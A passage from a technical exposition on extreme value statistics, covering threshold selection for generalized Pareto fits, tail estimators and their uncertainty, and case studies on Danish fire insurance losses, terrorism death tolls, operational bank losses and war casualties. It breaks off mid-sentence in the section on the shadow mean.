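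Testing many thresholds also raises the chance of a false alarm. The standard corrections assume the tests are independent, but these tests reuse the same large losses. Rounding can also affect which threshold is selected. When Belzile and Davison rounded their simulated data, the rate at which one Anderson–Darling procedure selected the lowest threshold changed by around 57% on average, because its software compared rounded data with unrounded simulations. Loss records are often rounded, as the wind losses were, to whole millions of dollars.

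### Extended GPD models

Extended models add flexibility near the threshold to make the choice of threshold less critical. In one of the simplest, the probability that an excess is at most y is G(y)^κ, where G(y) is the corresponding GPD probability and κ is a third parameter. Setting κ = 1 gives the ordinary GPD. For very large y, the probability of exceeding y is about κ times the GPD's, so the tail keeps the same ξ, while adjusting κ changes the curve's shape near the threshold to fit the data. An analyst can then use a lower threshold and more losses, or look for the threshold above which κ is consistent with 1.

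In small samples, κ is hard to estimate separately from σ and ξ. The estimates are strongly correlated, and the uncertainty about each parameter grows sharply, although uncertainty about return levels grows less. A wide interval for κ will also include 1 whether or not the GPD fits. Using a related model for the Padova rainfall, Belzile and Davison found no evidence against the ordinary GPD from the 88% quantile upwards, but suspected that the test lacked power.

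Splicing models describe the whole record, with one distribution below u, a GPD above it, and u as a parameter to estimate. This accounts for uncertainty about the threshold, but the estimate of where the tail begins then depends partly on the many ordinary losses. Murphy and colleagues left such models out of their comparison for this reason.

### An automated choice that carries its own uncertainty

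Murphy and colleagues choose the threshold by measuring how well a GPD reproduces resampled data. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. List candidate thresholds, usually quantiles of the record.
2. For a candidate u, draw a new sample of excesses, with replacement, from the recorded excesses over u. The new sample has as many excesses as the original.
3. Fit a GPD to the new sample, and compare its quantiles with the sample's own quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities. Average the absolute differences.
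4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 resamples, and average the results.
5. Do the same for every candidate, and choose the threshold with the smallest average.

The differences are large if the threshold is too low, because the GPD fits badly, and also if it is too high, because the resamples are small and their largest values are erratic. The average difference therefore increases with both bias and sampling error.

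In simulations with a known threshold of 1.0, the algorithm estimated the threshold far more accurately than two leading alternatives, a change-point test by Wadsworth and a Bayesian cross-validation method by Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan. With 1,200 observations, its root-mean-square error was 0.048, against 0.349 for Wadsworth's test and 0.536 for the cross-validation method. Murphy and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to a jump in the simulated density at the threshold. In a harder simulation without a jump, the errors were 0.526, 0.628 and 0.543, in the same order. The algorithm still estimated extreme losses better. For a level that one observation in 100,000 exceeds, its error was 3.0, against 4.5 and 5.6, mostly because its estimates varied less from sample to sample.

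Analysts usually select a threshold and then calculate confidence intervals as if it had been known in advance. To avoid this, Murphy and colleagues resample the entire record 200 times and select a threshold for each resample. They fit a GPD above each threshold, simulate 200 sets of excesses from that fit and refit the GPD to each set. This gives 40,000 estimates of the return level, whose spread reflects uncertainty about both the threshold and the GPD's parameters.

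| Simulated data | 95% intervals that contained the true value, threshold treated as known | The same, threshold uncertainty included | Average increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPD above 1.0, no jump (1,000 values) | 79% | 94% | 62% |
| Normal distribution (2,000 values) | 51% | 76% | 66% |

Both rows concern a level with an exceedance probability of 1/(100n), where n is the sample size. In the first simulation, the wider intervals almost reach their nominal 95% coverage. For the normal distribution, their coverage falls well short because slow convergence leaves some bias at every threshold in the record, and resampling cannot correct an error that all the candidate thresholds share.

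For the River Nidd, the algorithm selected a threshold of 67.1 cubic metres per second, which keeps about 97% of the recorded floods. It estimated ξ at 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46. Including threshold uncertainty widened the interval for the 1,000-year flood by 52%. The selected threshold barely changed when Murphy and colleagues changed the list of candidate thresholds. But Belzile and Davison applied the same method to the same 154 floods with their own list of candidates, and reported a threshold that keeps only 30 of them.

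### Comparing more than 40 procedures

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and test most of them by simulation. They drew samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions, with tails ranging from bounded to so heavy that the mean is infinite, and estimated the 1-in-1,000 loss. They mostly avoided distributions with an artificial break at the threshold, because these make selection too easy. They compared 18 procedures that use GPD fits at thresholds between the 80% and 98% quantiles, and 21 others, most of which use Hill's estimator. Hill's estimator fits an ordinary Pareto tail above the threshold, so it always gives a positive ξ.

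The benchmark for the GPD procedures was an "oracle" that uses the true answer to pick the threshold whose estimate comes closest to it. The oracle usually chose thresholds between the 87% and 90% quantiles, which keep 200 to 260 of the 2,000 losses. Many of the real procedures most often chose the lowest threshold available. Their median error was 1.6 to 2 times the oracle's for exponential data and 2.6 to 4 times for a heavy-tailed distribution with ξ = 0.5. Much of the error came from the maximum likelihood estimates themselves and would have remained under any selection rule.

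No procedure was best for every distribution. Among those based on GPD fits, Belzile and Davison single out two. Collings and colleagues adapted the algorithm of Murphy and colleagues to give more weight to the largest losses, and their version beat the original on heavy tails. The other is the Bayesian method of Northrop and colleagues, especially in a version that averages over thresholds instead of selecting one. Wadsworth's test was competitive when it worked, but it failed on a third of the samples. Del Castillo and Padilla's procedure looks for a stable ratio of standard deviation to mean. It was among the worst and kept returning the lowest threshold.

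Among the procedures based on Hill's estimator, one by Guillou and Hall had the least bias. A method by Danielsson and colleagues, which minimises the largest gap between fitted and observed quantiles, had the smallest mean squared error when ξ was below 0.25. Murphy and colleagues had found the same method considerably worse than the alternatives, so the ranking evidently depends on the test distributions and on which methods are compared. A method by Drees and Kaufmann returned no valid threshold in about 80% of cases. Several procedures with low average error failed badly on particular samples, which is a serious problem for an analyst with only one record.

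Dependence between observations caused more problems than most choices of method. When the simulated values came in clusters, as storms do, every procedure that did not account for the clustering overestimated high quantiles.

### Padova rainfall and what an analysis should report

The Padova series contains 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 mm, from July to September of 1878 to 2016. Belzile and Davison applied 14 threshold-selection procedures based on GPD fits. The selected thresholds kept between 34 and 663 days, and the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the 100-year return levels all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Errors in the scale and shape estimates partly cancel at levels close to the data.

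Procedures based on Hill's estimator gave 100-year levels that varied far more, from 48 to 348 mm. Neither extreme is credible, because rainfall exceeded 48 mm on about 45 days in those 139 summers and exceeded 118 mm on only one. Both estimates came from thresholds that kept more than 500 days, too many for a pure Pareto tail. Apart from these two and one of 70 mm, the 18 other estimates ranged from 107 to 180 mm.

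The narrow range of the GPD estimates offers only limited reassurance, because a 100-year level barely extends beyond a 139-year record. The table uses the return-level formula to extend four of the published fits to 10,000 years, assuming an unchanging climate. The standard errors are (1 + ξ)/√k, as before.

| Threshold | Days above it | ξ (standard error) | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
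| 13.6 mm | 663 | 0.08 (0.04) | 110 mm | about 220 mm |
| 22.5 mm | 332 | 0.12 (0.06) | 115 mm | about 260 mm |
| 37.9 mm | 100 | 0.24 (0.12) | 125 mm | about 400 mm |
| 53.1 mm | 34 | 0.09 (0.19) | 117 mm | about 250 mm |

A defensible analysis publishes a table like this one, showing several thresholds, the number of exceedances at each, and the resulting estimates at the level relevant to the decision. An analyst who reported only the first row would have the smallest standard error and the lowest estimate in the table. A steady drift in the estimates from row to row suggests that those at the lower thresholds are biased, while irregular jumps suggest sampling error. Here the estimates rise over three thresholds and then fall back when only 34 days remain, and the standard errors are too large to tell bias from sampling error.

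Each row also needs its own confidence interval, because the spread between thresholds shows only how much the estimate depends on the threshold. The four fits give 100-year levels within 15 mm of one another, but their 10,000-year levels differ by a factor of nearly two, even before the intervals are included.

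## Estimating how heavy the tail is, and how uncertain the estimate is

After choosing a threshold, an analyst estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the excesses above it. The common methods are maximum likelihood, the Hill estimator, probability-weighted moments and Bayesian estimation. They often give similar results for losses within the range of the record but can give very different results for much larger losses.

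### Maximum likelihood

For n recorded excesses y₁ to yₙ, maximum likelihood picks the σ and ξ that maximise

−n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ),

which is the logarithm of the GPD's density summed over the excesses. No formula gives the answer directly, but the search is easy. For any fixed ratio ξ/σ, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + (ξ/σ)yᵢ), so a computer only has to try different ratios.

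Maximum likelihood can return a positive, zero or negative ξ. Belzile and Davison note that its errors follow a normal distribution in large samples if ξ is above −0.5, as it is for every heavy tail. In small samples, the normal approximation can be poor and the estimates can be heavily biased. For ξ below −1, the likelihood grows without bound as the fitted upper limit on losses approaches the largest recorded loss, so software has to look for a local peak instead.

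### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator is the average of ln(Xᵢ/u) over the k largest losses, where u is the next largest loss. It is the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ for a pure Pareto tail. Its standard error is about ξ/√k. For ξ = 0.5 and 50 losses, this is 0.07, a third of the standard error for a GPD fit. It is smaller because assuming a pure Pareto tail fixes the scale at ξu, which leaves only ξ to estimate.

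That assumption fails for the industry example from the earlier sections (50 losses above $10 million in ten years, σ = 8, ξ = 0.5), because a pure Pareto tail with the same ξ would have σ = 5. With unlimited data from this industry, the Hill estimator with a $10 million threshold would converge to 0.68 instead of 0.5. A pure Pareto tail with ξ = 0.68 implies a billion-dollar loss about once every 180 years, but the true figure is once every 790 years.

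Shifting every loss by a constant also changes the Hill estimate. If the industry's insurer subtracts a $5 million deductible from each loss before recording it, the estimate rises from 0.68 to 1.0, even though the excesses, and therefore the ξ of the GPD, are unchanged. Both errors shrink at higher thresholds, where the tail is closer to a pure Pareto.

### Probability-weighted moments

Hydrologists often use probability-weighted moments, which need only two averages. One is the mean excess, m₁. The other, m₂, is the average of the smaller of two excesses drawn at random. For a GPD these equal σ/(1 − ξ) and σ/(2 − ξ), and solving the two equations gives

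ξ = 2 − m₁/(m₁ − m₂) and σ = m₁m₂/(m₁ − m₂).

In the industry example, m₁ is $16 million and m₂ is $5.33 million, which returns ξ = 0.5 and σ = 8.

Belzile and Davison say these estimators have good small-sample properties. On the Padova rainfall record, a closely related method gave almost the same estimates as maximum likelihood, and both were close to a Bayesian fit.

The method relies on the mean, so it requires ξ to be below 1. It fails without warning on a heavier tail, because m₂ cannot be negative and the formula therefore never returns a ξ above 1. An analyst who used only this method could never find evidence of an infinite mean. The usual standard errors also require a finite variance, and so a ξ below 0.5.

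### What fifty exceedances can establish

The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances, which is 1.5/√50 = 0.21 in the industry example. The usual 95% interval for ξ then runs from 0.08, where the tail is almost exponential, to 0.92, close to the value of 1 at which the mean becomes infinite. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 takes (1.5/0.1)² = 225 exceedances, or 45 years of records at five a year.

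To translate this into losses, we can set ξ to 0.2 and 0.8, each about 1.4 standard errors from the estimate. We hold the median excess at $6.63 million, because 50 losses determine the middle of the distribution much more precisely than its tail. The median excess of a GPD is (σ/ξ)(2^ξ − 1), so σ is $8.9 million when ξ is 0.2 and $7.2 million when ξ is 0.8.

| Average time between losses above | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 |
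|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.55 years | 0.53 years | 0.51 years |
| $100 million | 50 years | 8.8 years | 4.0 years |
| $1 billion | 1.3 million years | 790 years | 73 years |

All three tails give nearly the same frequency of losses above $20 million, and the record gives little basis for distinguishing them at higher losses. Over ten years, the expected number of losses above $100 million is 0.2, 1.1 or 2.5. Whether the estimate for a billion-dollar loss is once in 73 years or once in 1.3 million years therefore depends on two or three events. A longer record narrows the range, but even with 225 exceedances, moving ξ by one standard error in each direction gives return periods from 285 to 3,300 years.

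Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) compared such estimates with counting the share of observations above a level in *Data-driven estimation of tail probabilities under varying distributional assumptions*. Counting needs roughly 480/p observations to estimate a probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence. For the billion-dollar loss, that is 1.9 million exceedances. They found that a GPD fit can need more observations than counting for probabilities of about one in a million or higher, even when the data follow a GPD.

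That result applies to a fit that combines a version of the Hill estimator with an average of the losses. For maximum likelihood, large-sample theory gives about 110,000 exceedances for the same precision, if the exceedances follow a GPD exactly. An industry with 50 large losses has far too few for either method to be that precise. Its practical choice is between an imprecise extrapolation and no estimate at all, because counting past losses gives a probability of zero for any loss larger than the record.

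### Why inserting the best estimate understates risk

Analysts often put their best estimates of σ and ξ into the GPD formula and treat the result as the probability. This tends to understate the risk even if the estimate of ξ is as likely to be too high as too low.

The best estimate of the industry's 100-year loss is $352 million. If ξ is really 0.2, losses above that level come once in 9,800 years, and if it is really 0.8, they come once in 20 years. The true yearly probability can be at most one percentage point below the expected 1%, but at ξ = 0.8 it is four points above. Weighting ξ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 by one quarter, one half and one quarter gives the standard deviation of 0.21 that the record implies. With those weights, losses above $352 million come once in 56 years on average.

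Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, measured this effect by simulation. They generated 5,000 records of 50 annual maxima, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to each by maximum likelihood, and calculated how often a new year's maximum would exceed the fitted return level. New maxima exceeded the fitted 200-year levels more than once in 100 years, instead of once in 200. The simulated data came from the same family of distributions that they fitted, so the whole error came from ignoring uncertainty about the parameters.

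Bayesian estimation deals with this uncertainty directly. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of σ and ξ are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. The probability that the next excess is larger than y is then an average over the posterior:

P(Y > y | data) = ∫∫ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) · p(σ, ξ | data) dσ dξ.

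Statisticians call the result the *predictive distribution*. With the three weighted values of ξ as a simplified posterior, a billion-dollar loss comes about once in 245 years, more than three times as often as the best estimate suggests. (The average has to be over yearly rates. Averaging the three return periods would give about 340,000 years.) The value ξ = 0.8 accounts for 84% of the averaged rate, though it has only a quarter of the weight. The heaviest plausible tail dominates the prediction more as losses get larger. For a $10 billion loss, ξ = 0.8 accounts for 97% of the rate, and the return period is 5,000 years, compared with 78,000 under the best estimate.

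The prior matters because a short record does little to rule out a large ξ. Suppose the weights above came from a prior under which the three values of ξ were equally plausible. If 0.8 were instead a tenth as plausible as each of the others, the same losses would give a return period of 790 years, which happens to match the best estimate. If it were twice as plausible as each of the others, the return period would be 166 years. If the prior allows a ξ of 1 or more, the predicted average loss also becomes infinite.

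One response, taken by Jewson and colleagues, is to look for priors under which events given a probability of 1% happen 1% of the time. Theory gives such a prior for ten of the twelve models they consider, but not for the GPD or the full generalized extreme value distribution. For those two, they tested several methods and found one that greatly reduces the error.

*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) reports a similar test, which used simulated 50-year records with ten observations a year to predict the largest value over the following 100 to 100,000 years. Under maximum likelihood, too many of the new maxima fell in the top and bottom tenths of the predicted range. Bayesian predictions did much better, using a compromise between two standard priors that the paper does not claim is optimal. These results are averages over many simulated records, so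 they cannot show that a prior suits a particular hazard.

A predictive distribution also shows how bad the next extreme loss could be, which a return level does not. In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) fitted a GPD to 4,055 losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. Assuming a stable process, they predict with 95% probability that a loss at least as bad as the worst 1% on record would cost between about €5 billion and €37 billion. The upper figure is only slightly above the largest recorded loss, €35 billion. About 40 losses in 44 years were in that worst 1%, so if that rate holds, one loss this severe should fall outside the predicted range about every 20 years.

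### Danish fire losses

The Danish fire insurance record described in the first section shows how much these uncertainties matter. Its losses cover damage to buildings and contents as well as lost profits, in millions of kroner at 1985 prices. The table lists McNeil's five maximum likelihood threshold fits. He also repeated the fit at the 10 million threshold twice, once without the largest loss, 263 million, and once with an invented loss of 350 million added.

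| Threshold | Exceedances | ξ (standard error) | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 103 | 477 |
| 10, largest loss removed | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 77 | 201 |
| 10, loss of 350 added | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 118 | 469 |

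Removing one of the 109 losses, a fire that cost 263 million, lowers ξ by 0.11, which is less than one standard error, but it cuts the estimated 1-in-10,000 loss by a third, to 201 million. That is well below the loss from the fire itself. An analyst who excluded the fire as an outlier would have concluded that losses of its size occur less than twice a century, even though the eleven-year record contained one.

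The same changes affect reinsurance prices. McNeil calculated the average payout on a contract that covers the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner, a range with only six recorded losses. With the threshold at 10 million, the payout averages 0.13 million per loss above 1 million. It falls to 0.09 million without the largest fire and rises to 0.19 million with the invented one. Lowering the threshold to 4 million raises the average payout to 0.24 million, a larger change than removing or adding a fire. McNeil observes that a cautious insurer might prefer the lower threshold even though the GPD fits slightly worse there, while one competing for business might prefer the higher threshold because it gives a lower price.

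The evidence for a heavy tail is much firmer than the evidence for any particular ξ. Six of the seven estimates are at least three standard errors above zero, and the other, from 36 losses, is 2.4 above. Resnick argued in *Discussion of the Danish data on large fire insurance losses* that several other statistical techniques support McNeil's conclusions. The estimate of ξ still depends on the choice of estimator. McNeil's ordinary Pareto fit to the whole record, which amounts to using the Hill estimator with a threshold of 1 million, implies ξ = 0.79, whereas his GPD fit to the same losses gives 0.60.

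### An attack as large as those of 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard based the terrorism estimate in the first section on far more data, the 994 attacks in their database that killed at least ten people. They resampled this record 10,000 times. For each resample, they fitted a tail and calculated the probability that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. Averaging those probabilities accounts for uncertainty in the parameters, much as a Bayesian prediction does.

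The table compares their tail models. The stretched exponential has a tail heavier than an exponential tail and lighter than a power-law tail. The logarithm of its exceedance probability falls as a power of the loss.

| Tail model | Probability of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from ten deaths upwards | 29.9% | 20.3–40.5% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated | 34.7% | 18.2–66.9% |
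| Stretched exponential from ten deaths upwards | 18.7% | 11.5–27.2% |
| Lognormal from ten deaths upwards | 11.2% | 6.3–17.2% |

The power-law fits have a density exponent of 2.4, which gives a tail index of 1.4 and a ξ of 0.71. Using this exponent alone gives a probability of 32%, close to the 29.9% from resampling, so with 994 attacks in the tail, uncertainty about the exponent has little effect. The choice of model matters much more. The lognormal and the stretched exponential both have a limiting ξ of zero, yet statistical tests could not distinguish either of them from the power law. The three models' probabilities for an attack of this size differ by a factor of less than three because all three curves follow the data closely up to several hundred deaths, but they would diverge for much larger attacks.

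The estimate also depends on where the tail starts. In about half of the resamples, the fitting procedure started the tail at nine or ten deaths. In 15%, it started it at four or five, which gave a heavier tail, with ξ of about 0.83. These resamples explain why the interval in the second row is much wider.

The published range of 11–35% covers only the best estimates from the four fits. Their intervals together run from 6% to 67%. Estimates from other groupings and data vary even more. The estimate from a second database, the Global Terrorism Database, was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 3% when the start of the tail was estimated and 23% when it was set at ten deaths. Clauset and Woodard count only a probability below 1% as unlikely, so nearly all of these figures support their main claim that the attack was not a statistical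 outlier. The figures are too imprecise to support much more.

The same models forecast the probability of at least one attack on this scale in 2012–2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the probability was 46% under the power law, 31% under the stretched exponential and 19% under the lognormal. With 400 a year, it was 12%, 7% and 4%. The assumed frequency of attacks changed these forecasts more than the choice of tail model did.

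Intervals produced by resampling can contain the true value less often than their stated rate. Clauset and Woodard tested their method on simulated power-law data and found it accurate to within a few percent for samples of about a hundred or more. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, ran the method 1,000 times on each of six simulated set-ups and checked how often its 90% intervals contained the true probability. They did so about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

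One of the failures was on data from a GPD, where the method tended to start the power law too low and so made the tail too heavy. The other was on data that combined real records of small attacks with a power-law tail. Each simulated record had 1,000 attacks, of which only about 75 would have killed ten or more people. The real record has 994 attacks that deadly, so the test was harder than the actual case, but closer to applying the method to a rarer kind of disaster.

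### Errors in the record

All these standard errors and intervals treat the recorded losses as correct. McNeil considers uncertainty about the data potentially as serious as uncertainty about the parameters or the model. His experiment shows that misrecording or omitting one of the largest losses can change the estimated tail substantially, while mistakes in smaller losses have much less effect, so the largest losses are the ones to check first.

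Rounding is usually the mildest problem. The Global Terrorism Database contains far too many attacks with exactly 10, 20, 100 or 200 deaths, and Clauset and Woodard suspect that these round numbers explain why a power law fitted the data poorly. Because death tolls are whole numbers, Pacifici and colleagues use a discrete version of the GPD, in which the probability of an excess of z deaths is the GPD's probability of an excess between z and z + 1.

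Small disagreements about an attack's death toll barely change the estimated rate of attacks that large. The two terrorism databases put the toll of 11 September at 2,749 and 2,763. With a tail index of 1.4, using the larger number lowers the estimated rate by less than 1%. Doubling the toll would lower it by 62%.

Missing events can distort the estimate more, and whether an event is missing may depend on how a database defines terrorism. The second-largest event in the Global Terrorism Database is a massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, with 1,180 reported deaths. The other database omits it, and its second-largest attack, after 11 September, killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard attribute the difference to the Global Terrorism Database's broader definition of terrorism, which includes some genocidal and criminal acts. Another *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future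 probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) calls the smaller database's definition very broad too, and would label some of its entries war crimes.

How a database divides events has a similar effect. The Global Terrorism Database sometimes spread the deaths from one attack evenly over several records. Clauset and Woodard had to recombine these records, because otherwise one large event would count as several moderate ones and the tail would look lighter.

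Missing records are a major concern in seismology, especially for historical and very small earthquakes. A third *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) compares terrorism data with earthquake records and judges that few large terrorist attacks are likely to be missing. For many other harms, large events are also much better documented than small ones, but gaps among the small ones can still distort the estimated tail. If half of the industry's losses between $10 million and $20 million went unreported while every larger loss was recorded, probability-weighted moments would give a ξ of 0.41 instead of 0.5, even with an endless record. The billion-dollar loss would then appear to occur once in about 1,460 years instead of 790. Missing the smallest losses above the threshold thus makes the largest ones look rarer. Raising the threshold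 to $20 million removes the error but leaves only about 19 of the original 50 losses to fit.

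## Infinite averages and the upper limit on harm

When ξ is 1 or more, a GPD's expected loss and expected shortfall are infinite, but an analyst can still calculate probabilities, quantiles and return levels from it.

Estimates in that range are common for catastrophes. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) collect published estimates of the tail index α, where a value of 1 or less means an infinite mean. These include 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses.

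### Averages that never settle

A computer can generate a variable with an infinite mean by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculating 1/U. The result exceeds x with probability 1/x, which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Half of the results are below 2 and 99% are below 100. Results between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the mean. Results between 10 and 100 contribute another 2.3, because they are ten times as large and a tenth as common. Every further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. If α were 2, each band would add a tenth as much as the one before and the mean would be finite, while if α were 0.5, each band would add 3.2 times as much as the one before.

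The average loss in an actual record therefore tends to grow with the record's length. With α = 1, the largest of n losses is typically around n times the smallest possible loss, so a record ten times as long usually covers one more band, and its average is higher by about 2.3 times the smallest possible loss. With α = 0.5, a record ten times as long typically has an average about ten times as high. An insurer that based its premiums on its average past claim would keep raising them as it collected more data.

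### When pooling makes risk worse

Suppose that n insurers face one independent loss each and agree to share the total equally. Each loss exceeds x with probability x^(−α). A very large total almost always comes from a single very large loss, so for each insurer's share to exceed x, one of the n losses has to exceed nx. The probability of this is approximately

n · (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) · x^(−α).

Pooling among n insurers therefore multiplies each insurer's probability of a very large payment by n^(1−α). For ten insurers, the probability falls to a tenth if α = 2 and stays the same if α = 1. If α = 0.5, it more than triples, because each insurer is now exposed to ten potentially extreme losses and dividing the total by ten is not enough to offset that.

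When α is below 1, this penalty also applies outside the far tail. Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich give an example of two independent losses with α = 0.5, where every quantile of the sum exceeds the sum of the two quantiles. The 99% quantile of one such loss is 10,000 times the smallest possible loss. For an insurer that takes half of each of two such losses, the 99% quantile is almost exactly 20,000 times that minimum. Chen and Wang report more generally that spreading a fixed exposure over several independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less never lowers the probability of exceeding any level. They also describe market models in which insurers respond by refusing to share such risks or by not offering cover.

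If every contract has a maximum payout, however, the insurer's losses have a finite mean, and a large enough pool reduces its risk. Customers or the public then bear the part of each loss above the maximum.

### The dispute over bank losses

Banks call losses from fraud, faulty systems, lawsuits and damaged buildings operational losses. For example, fraudulent trading cost Société Générale $6 billion. The Basel II banking rules let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it had to hold against such losses. The requirement was set at the 99.9% value at risk over one year, which is the amount that the year's losses have a 0.1% chance of exceeding, so the choice of tail model directly affected how much capital the bank needed.

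Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), fitted GPDs to more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, pooled into eight business lines, and concluded that the GPD described the tails well. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, report that six of his eight estimates of ξ were above 1, the highest being 1.39 for commercial banking. If ξ is above 1 for even one line, the whole bank's expected loss is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb count three lines where ξ is significantly above 1 at the 95% level (corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement), whereas Chen and Wang count two.

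In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined what values like these would mean for banks. One consequence, which they named the "one loss causes ruin problem", is that under such a model a single loss can exceed all of a bank's capital, or even its entire value.

Dutta and Perry reached a different conclusion from American data collected in 2004. They found that GPD fits often did not work, and proposed a distribution called the g-and-h instead. It transforms a standard normal variable Z into

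X = ((e^(gZ) − 1)/g) · e^(hZ²/2),

where g controls the skewness and h the heaviness of the tail. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, show that the limiting ξ of this distribution is h. The fitted values of h for whole banks were between 0.10 and 0.35, which gives a finite mean.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the g-and-h approaches its limit very slowly. With g = 2 and h = 0.2, both within the fitted ranges, the GPD that matches the distribution's level, slope and curvature at its 90% quantile has ξ = 1.07. The matching ξ is 0.83 at the 99% quantile and still 0.72 at the 99.9% quantile. Moscadelli's fit for asset management used the largest 107 of 1,109 losses, which puts its threshold close to the 90% quantile. An analyst who fits a GPD at that level could therefore estimate an infinite mean for losses whose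 true mean is finite.

Pooling different banks can have the same effect. Suppose every bank has exponential losses, which are light-tailed, but banks differ in size. The smallest banks supply 90% of the pooled losses, with a mean of 1 million euros. Larger banks supply 9% with a mean of 10 million, 0.9% with a mean of 100 million and 0.1% with a mean of 1 billion.

| Loss | Probability that a pooled loss is larger |
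|---|---|
| 1 million euros | 42% |
| 10 million | 4.2% |
| 100 million | 0.42% |
| 1 billion | 0.037% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 22 million |

Up to 1 billion euros, each tenfold increase in the loss divides the probability by ten or slightly more, as in a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Beyond 1 billion, the probability falls much faster because the banks in the pool are too small for losses to keep following that pattern. The mean loss is 3.7 million euros, whereas extrapolating from the losses below 1 billion would suggest an infinite mean.

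Mixing does not fully explain the heavy tails, however. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, plotted each bank's losses separately and still found that a Pareto-type distribution suited most business lines. This supports heavy tails within individual banks, though such a tail can have a finite mean. By 2016, the Basel Committee was planning to abolish the internal-model approach, as Moscadelli (2016) told a banking conference in *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test*.

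### How much the limit matters

No disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll cannot be infinite. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit recorded losses best. Such a model may describe death tolls well up to some level but still give a meaningless mean.

The simplest correction is to *cap* the distribution at an upper limit H by counting every larger loss as H. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of a bank worth $10 billion, for which a modelled loss of $15 billion has the same result as a loss of $10 billion, namely ruin. For a Pareto distribution that starts at L, the capped mean is

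L + ∫ (L/x)^α dx, with x running from L to H.

This equals L · (1 + ln(H/L)) when α = 1 and 2√(LH) − L when α = 0.5. For disasters that kill at least 10,000 people (L), with a limit of 8 billion (H), the mean is about 146,000 deaths if α = 1 and 17.9 million if α = 0.5. Doubling H raises the first figure by about 5% and the second by 41%. The first rises less because each band contributes equally to the mean when α = 1, and doubling H adds only part of one more band, whereas the bands nearest the limit contribute most of the mean when α = 0.5.

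*Truncation* removes the probability above H and scales up the rest to add up to one. The mean is then about 136,000 deaths if α = 1 and 8.9 million if α = 0.5. World population is known to within a few percent, so for α = 0.5 the choice between capping and truncation affects the mean far more than uncertainty about H does.

Limits on monetary losses are less clear. Cirillo and Taleb applied a limit of 100 billion to Moscadelli's estimates for corporate finance. Halving that limit barely changed the 99% value at risk but lowered the expected shortfall by 13%. A limit also matters when the mean is finite. For asset management, where ξ was 0.85, the limit of 100 billion lowered the expected shortfall by 24%, because a substantial part of the average still comes from losses larger than any bank could suffer.

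### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb prefer a smooth approach to the limit. They call the resulting average the *shadow mean*, because the recorded losses do not reveal it. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The method has four steps:

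1. Express each death toll Y as a share of the world population at the time, and multiply it by the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. This population is also the upper limit H.
2. Choose a threshold L and transform each toll above it into Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).
3. Fit a GPD with parameters ξ and σ to the excesses of Z over L.
4. Convert the fitted distribution back with Y = H − (H − L) · e^((L − Z)/H), and calculate its mean.

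The transformation leaves a toll of L unchanged and sends a toll of H to infinity, which removes the upper limit before the fit. It barely changes tolls far below H. The Second World War's 73 million deaths are equivalent to 228 million in the 2015 population, and the transformation raises this figure to about 231 million. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China killed about 19% of the world population, the largest share in the record. Their adjusted toll rises from 1.35 billion to 1.50 billion. A toll of 90% of the population, or 6.5 billion, would become 16.6 billion.

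In step 4, the shadow mean is

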